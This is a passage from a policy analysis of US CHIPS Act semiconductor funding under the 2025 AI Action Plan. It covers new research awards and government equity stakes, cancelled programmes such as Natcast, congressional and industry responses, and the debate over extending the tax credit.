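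The July letters of intent are for hardware that runs AI, which is a different aim. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies* lists $300 million, the largest sum, for GlobalFoundries to put optical connections next to AI processors. Kepler could receive $245 million for a new type of memory, and Multibeam $140 million for equipment to stack and connect chips. The letters are not binding, and Commerce still has to complete its checks.

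Cytera calls this a welcome shift from subsidising factories to supporting the technologies that limit AI computing. The argument for it is that a modest sum can attract private money to a bottleneck, whereas copying Taiwan's factories would be very expensive. Cytera also praises the funding for avoiding permanent state ownership. But Commerce requires a minority stake in all seven companies and has not said when it would sell. That includes GlobalFoundries, which had kept its earlier manufacturing award without giving up shares. The shift is also small so far, since $874 million is less than 3% of the direct funding for manufacturing.

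Quantum computing is due to receive more money than AI. GlobalFoundries signed a final $375 million contract for quantum research, with payments tied to milestones over five years, according to Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries finalises $375 million CHIPS award* (2026). Two smaller contracts followed in November, one with Atom Computing for up to $100 million (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Atom Computing*, 2026) and one with Diraq for up to $38 million (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq*, 2026).

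The money in the October letters is mainly for energy. Two fusion companies, Helion and Commonwealth Fusion Systems, could receive $260 million of the $389 million, according to Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026). Vertical Semiconductor's $73 million is for delivering power to advanced computers.

If the three final quantum contracts are part of the $2 billion in preliminary awards, the new research funding totals about $4.2 billion. Almost half is for quantum computing. SandboxAQ and the seven July letters make up about a third, and only SandboxAQ's share, 12% of the total, is for using AI to improve how chips are made.

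### Cancelled research programmes

Commerce cancelled far more than it has so far offered in new awards. The cancelled research awards were worth about $7.8 billion, including $7.4 billion for Natcast, a nonprofit set up to run the National Semiconductor Technology Center. Congress had ordered the centre's creation to bring companies, universities and government together for research. Natcast had signed up 200 members and planned shared facilities, including one where companies could test new designs before mass production.

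In August 2025 Commerce told Natcast that its award was void, citing the Government Corporation Control Act, which bars agencies from creating a corporation to act on their behalf unless Congress has specifically authorised it. The Justice Department had earlier advised that Natcast was lawful, then reversed its view. Commerce officials also told GAO that they had changed the centre to match the administration's priorities, so the legal problem was not the only reason. Natcast closed in September. Commerce recovered most of the money it had paid, but lost $64.1 million in closing costs and at least two years of planning.

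The cancellation of SMART USA, the $285 million institute for digital twins, is harder to reconcile with the plan. Its computer models would have used live data from chipmaking equipment to adjust how that equipment ran. This purpose was close to the plan's second action, and more directly related to manufacturing than SandboxAQ's materials research. The Semiconductor Research Corporation, which operated the institute and received the award, estimated that such models could cut development and manufacturing costs by more than 35%. Commerce ended the award in December 2025, less than five months after the plan, and told GAO that the award did not fit the administration's priorities. The institute had more than 100 members when it closed in February 2026.

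Research on advanced packaging, which connects chips so that they work faster together, also stalled. Commerce had awarded $100 million each to Absolics, Applied Materials and Arizona State University in January 2025. One recipient completed milestones from May 2025 onwards but received no payment for them, and stopped work in February 2026. Commerce terminated another award in April. In July it offered Multibeam $140 million for packaging research, this time in exchange for equity.

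Congress requires Commerce to run the research centre and a packaging programme, but GAO found in August 2026 that the department had no detailed plan or timeline for meeting those requirements. Commerce had issued a charter in April under which it would run the centre itself. By May it had not yet approached the Defense Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation, all of which the law expects to take part. It had also let a legally required industry advisory committee lapse. GAO added that Commerce's public information on the new awards did not explain how they fitted the programmes Congress had created. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendations, which call for plans and timelines by August 2027.

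## How did chip companies and Congress respond?

Chip companies praised the AI Action Plan in general terms but focused their lobbying on the investment tax credit, which the plan's semiconductor section does not mention. Congress kept the CHIPS Act and made the credit more generous. Senators from both parties criticised the government's Intel stake, but Commerce was still asking companies for equity a year later.

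### What the industry had asked for

The White House invited public comments before it wrote the plan. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), or SIA, whose members account for 99% of US chip industry sales, replied on 14 March. It wanted the tax credit to continue beyond 2026 and also cover chip design and research. It argued that building and running a factory in the United States had cost 25% to 50% more than abroad before the incentives.

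SIA also asked Commerce to limit award requirements "unrelated to U.S. economic and national security". The plan's wording on "extraneous" requirements is similar, but SIA included a test for which requirements to limit. That test is loose, because supporters of childcare plans could argue that childcare helps national security by keeping factories staffed.

| SIA's request, March 2025 | The plan's semiconductor section | What happened later |
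|---|---|---|
| Extend the tax credit beyond 2026 | Not mentioned | Deadline unchanged in late November 2026 |
| Widen the credit to design and research | Not mentioned | Industry still asking for design in 2026 |
| Limit unrelated award requirements | Remove "extraneous" requirements | Commerce relaxed some conditions |
| Pay companies as their signed awards require | Not mentioned | Commerce paused Intel's grants, then paid them early in exchange for shares |
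| Finish awards that had only preliminary terms | Not mentioned | Two of 12 companies had final awards by mid-July 2026 |
| Continue the research programmes | Review them to speed the use of AI tools | Commerce cancelled awards worth about $7.8 billion |

The plan's goal of a better financial return for the government came from the president's own complaints about the Biden awards and was not among SIA's recommendations for the award programme. SIA wrote that chip companies were already using AI to coordinate equipment across the more than 1,000 steps of making a chip. They had commercial reasons to adopt these tools whether or not the White House encouraged it.

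### Reactions to the plan

The day after the plan's release, the White House published a page of favourable statements, *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, welcomed the plan's emphasis on chip manufacturing and repeated the company's promise to invest $200 billion in US manufacturing and research. Arm, which designs processors, praised the administration for encouraging investment in AI, chips and energy.

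Neither company mentioned award conditions or returns for the taxpayer. Jay Timmons, the head of the National Association of Manufacturers, came closer to addressing the plan's second action when he said factories had used machine vision and digital twins for years.

The White House chose these statements, so they are poor evidence of how the whole industry felt. It quoted neither SIA nor SEMI, the trade association for the wider chip supply chain, including equipment and materials companies. The statements also came a month before the Intel deal, when companies had less reason to think that "return" might mean a government stake in their businesses.

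### How companies responded to the new terms

Award holders said less in public about the changes to their contracts. Commerce had amended 14 companies' awards by April 2026, yet the Congressional Research Service found in July that only Intel, Micron and TSMC had announced changes to their awards or total investment. The other companies probably welcomed looser workforce terms, which save money and paperwork, but a company gains little by telling local residents that it no longer has to provide childcare.

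Intel was more open about the drawbacks of giving the government equity, because it had to warn its investors. It said in a filing, which Senator Elizabeth Warren later quoted, that the government's stake might discourage other companies from doing deals with it, hurt its business abroad or bring it under foreign subsidy laws. Companies list risks like these partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning does not show that Intel expected them all to happen. At least one important partner, Nvidia, was not discouraged. It agreed to develop products with Intel the following month and later bought shares.

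Intel's directors considered the terms unattractive but accepted them after pressure from the Commerce Department. GlobalFoundries said in August 2025 that the government had taken no stake in it, but in July 2026 it signed a letter of intent that would give the government a stake in return for new research money. GlobalFoundries could refuse more easily than Intel because it was being offered new money, while Intel would have had to give up grants it was counting on.

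### Congress keeps the law and raises the credit

Congress did not act on Trump's request in March 2025 to repeal the CHIPS Act. In July, before the plan came out, it raised the tax credit from 25% to 35% in its budget law.

SIA had asked for a credit that lasted longer and covered more activities, but Congress instead raised the rate and left the deadline at the end of 2026. A higher rate helps companies that are ready to build much more than those still choosing a site.

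The increase of ten percentage points was still worth $2 billion on a factory with $20 billion of qualifying costs. Only four companies were awarded more than that in direct CHIPS funding. A company planning a large factory therefore probably gained more from the budget law than it could from having a few award conditions removed.

### The argument over equity

Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Lutnick on 3 September 2025 to object that the government had given Intel billions of dollars without safeguards for workers or taxpayers (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). Under the original award, Intel had agreed to expand childcare, work closely with unions, share excess profits and generally avoid buying back its shares for five years. Warren said the new deal left Intel free to drop planned factories and move jobs abroad. She also criticised the government for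 accepting no board seat and agreeing to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

She asked Lutnick nine questions and wanted answers by 17 September. The questions covered the legal authority for the deal, who had negotiated it, how the government could sell its stake, and what would protect taxpayers if the shares fell.

She called Intel "a failing company" and the stake an extremely risky investment, but by 3 December 2026 the shares were worth about three times what the government had exchanged for them. She was wrong that Trump had asked for nothing in return, since the government received shares and warrants. The higher share price does not resolve her complaint about factories, however, because Intel could still cancel its Ohio plant without losing any of the award.

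Warren disagreed with Trump over what the government had given up to get the shares, not over public ownership itself. She and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed an amendment to the CHIPS Act that would have required Commerce to obtain warrants, equity or senior debt (which a company must repay before its other debts) in exchange for funding. She wanted the government to use such stakes to keep companies focused on long-term investment.

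Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who drafted the foundation of the CHIPS Act, objected to the stake itself, saying the law was never meant to let the government take a major stake in Intel or any other large company (Nazzaro, 2026, *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*). His view has some support, because Congress passed the Act without the Warren-Sanders amendment, which would have required equity. But leaving out that requirement did not forbid equity stakes, and the Justice Department argues that the Act expressly allows the Intel deal.

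The administration has defended the stakes mainly as good business. Lutnick said taxpayers were getting "a piece of the action" in the Intel deal. In July 2026, when Commerce announced plans to take stakes in seven more companies, NIST said the stakes would "enhance the return for the U.S. taxpayer", and Lutnick promised stronger domestic production and high-paying jobs. This defense fits the plan's language about returns, but it does not address Young's point about what Congress intended or Warren's about Intel's freedom to abandon factories.

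The senators' objections did not stop the policy. Taylor-Kale wrote in July 2026 that the Intel shareholders who had sued were doing what Congress "seems unable to do". Letters and public criticism do not bind the Commerce Department, and senators who want better terms for government stakes may not support a bill from colleagues who oppose such stakes entirely.

### Oversight

A House Science subcommittee held a hearing on the AI Action Plan on 14 January 2026. The only witness was Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which led the work on the plan. The Commerce Department, not his office, runs the chip awards.

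Chips were a minor topic in the preparations for the hearing. The House Science Committee's background paper, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), has one sentence on the plan's chip directives, and none of its five main questions is about chips. The sentence covers the removal of extraneous requirements but omits the return for taxpayers. It also misstates the second action as a review of grants to speed up the manufacture of AI chips, when the White House had asked for more use of AI in making chips of any kind. A committee working from that summary could count a new AI chip factory as progress on the directive even if the factory used no new AI tools.

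The House appropriations subcommittee that oversees Commerce's budget drew attention to two more relevant details, upside sharing and project milestones, and reminded NIST that the law requires it to update Congress on its semiconductor funds. Commerce removed both terms from Intel's award, so full reports would show lawmakers how much the government had given up in other contracts too. The Congressional Research Service suggests Congress could also ask for regular updates on companies still waiting for awards, but warns that extra reporting could slow the programme if NIST lacks the staff, which is a concern after the recent cuts.

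GAO has produced the most detailed oversight so far, because Congress ordered a series of reports on the programme in the same defence law that created it. The three GAO recommendations that Commerce accepted in August 2026 concern only the research programmes. Commerce has not promised GAO any change in how it negotiates equity or relaxes conditions on manufacturing awards. GAO plans to examine Intel's projects further in later reports.

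### The deadlines at the end of 2026

The CHIPS Act provided new manufacturing money only through fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September. Commerce continued to amend awards after that date, but Congress would have to provide more money for another round on the same scale.

The tax credit has a stricter deadline, because a company must begin construction by the end of 2026 to qualify, although it can finish later. If TSMC and Micron have not started some of the factories in their larger promised investments by then, those factories could miss a credit worth far more than the companies' CHIPS awards, and the companies might delay or shrink them.

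Industry groups spent much of 2026 asking for more time. In May, SEMI and 23 member companies wrote to Congress calling for a multi-year extension, according to the trade publication I-Connect007. In July, SEMI took company tax specialists to Congress to make the same case, according to Read's *SEMI Brings Semiconductor Industry Tax Leaders to Capitol Hill*.

Two bills would extend the credit by five years, through 2031. Representatives Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican, and Brendan Boyle, a Democrat, introduced the SEMI Investment Act in the House. It would also make suppliers of critical materials eligible, according to Semiconductor For You's *SEMI Applauds Introduction of New Bill to Extend U.S. Tax Credit*. The bill had not become law by late November, and the old deadline still applied.

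The Senate bill, S. 5809, came much later. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced it on 19 November 2026, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력*. Samsung's main US factories are in Texas, and TSMC's are in Arizona. The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee, whose Republican and Democratic leaders had said in August that they would pursue an extension. Two days after the bill's introduction, SIA called on Congress to pass it before the end of the year.

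Pat Gelsinger, who ran Intel when it won its CHIPS award, wants the tax credit to last until 2032. He argues that choosing a site, getting permits and building a factory takes years, so companies need a reliable credit more than a high rate that lasts only a short time. He says tariffs can't replace the credit because they give companies a reason to build in the United States but don't make the investment affordable, as the credit does. He points to flat-panel displays, where Chinese companies with heavy state support went from almost no production in 2004 to 72% of the world LCD market in 2024.

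Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants Congress to let the credit end. Michel (2026), in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, calls it a subsidy for data centres and the expansion of AI. The credit goes to chipmakers and equipment makers, so data centres benefit only indirectly, through a larger or cheaper supply of chips. But his criticism has some merit where AI demand is already leading companies to build factories. Worldwide chip sales in March 2026 were 79% higher by value than a year earlier, and TSMC brought forward production in Arizona because of orders for AI chips.

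A 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that US chip companies began hiring in anticipation of federal money as early as June 2021, more than a year before the CHIPS Act became law. This is some evidence that companies respond to expected subsidies. The finding concerns government support in general, so it does not show how many factories depend on the tax credit.

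The case for an extension is stronger for the older chips used in products such as cars. TSMC and other large manufacturers plan to make fewer of them as they move towards advanced chips. The Congressional Research Service lists a longer credit as one way to support US production. Congress could limit an extension to these older chips, which would address part of Michel's objection.

Cost could be an obstacle to extending the credit. SIA's 2025 submission cited an official estimate of $8.4 billion for a ten-year extension, but that figure dates from 2024, when the rate was 25%. At 35%, the credit on just $25 billion of qualifying investment would exceed $8.4 billion, and companies have announced over $825 billion of chip projects since the CHIPS Act passed. Many of those projects have already started and would get the credit without an extension, but a five-year extension would probably still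 cost far more than the old estimate.
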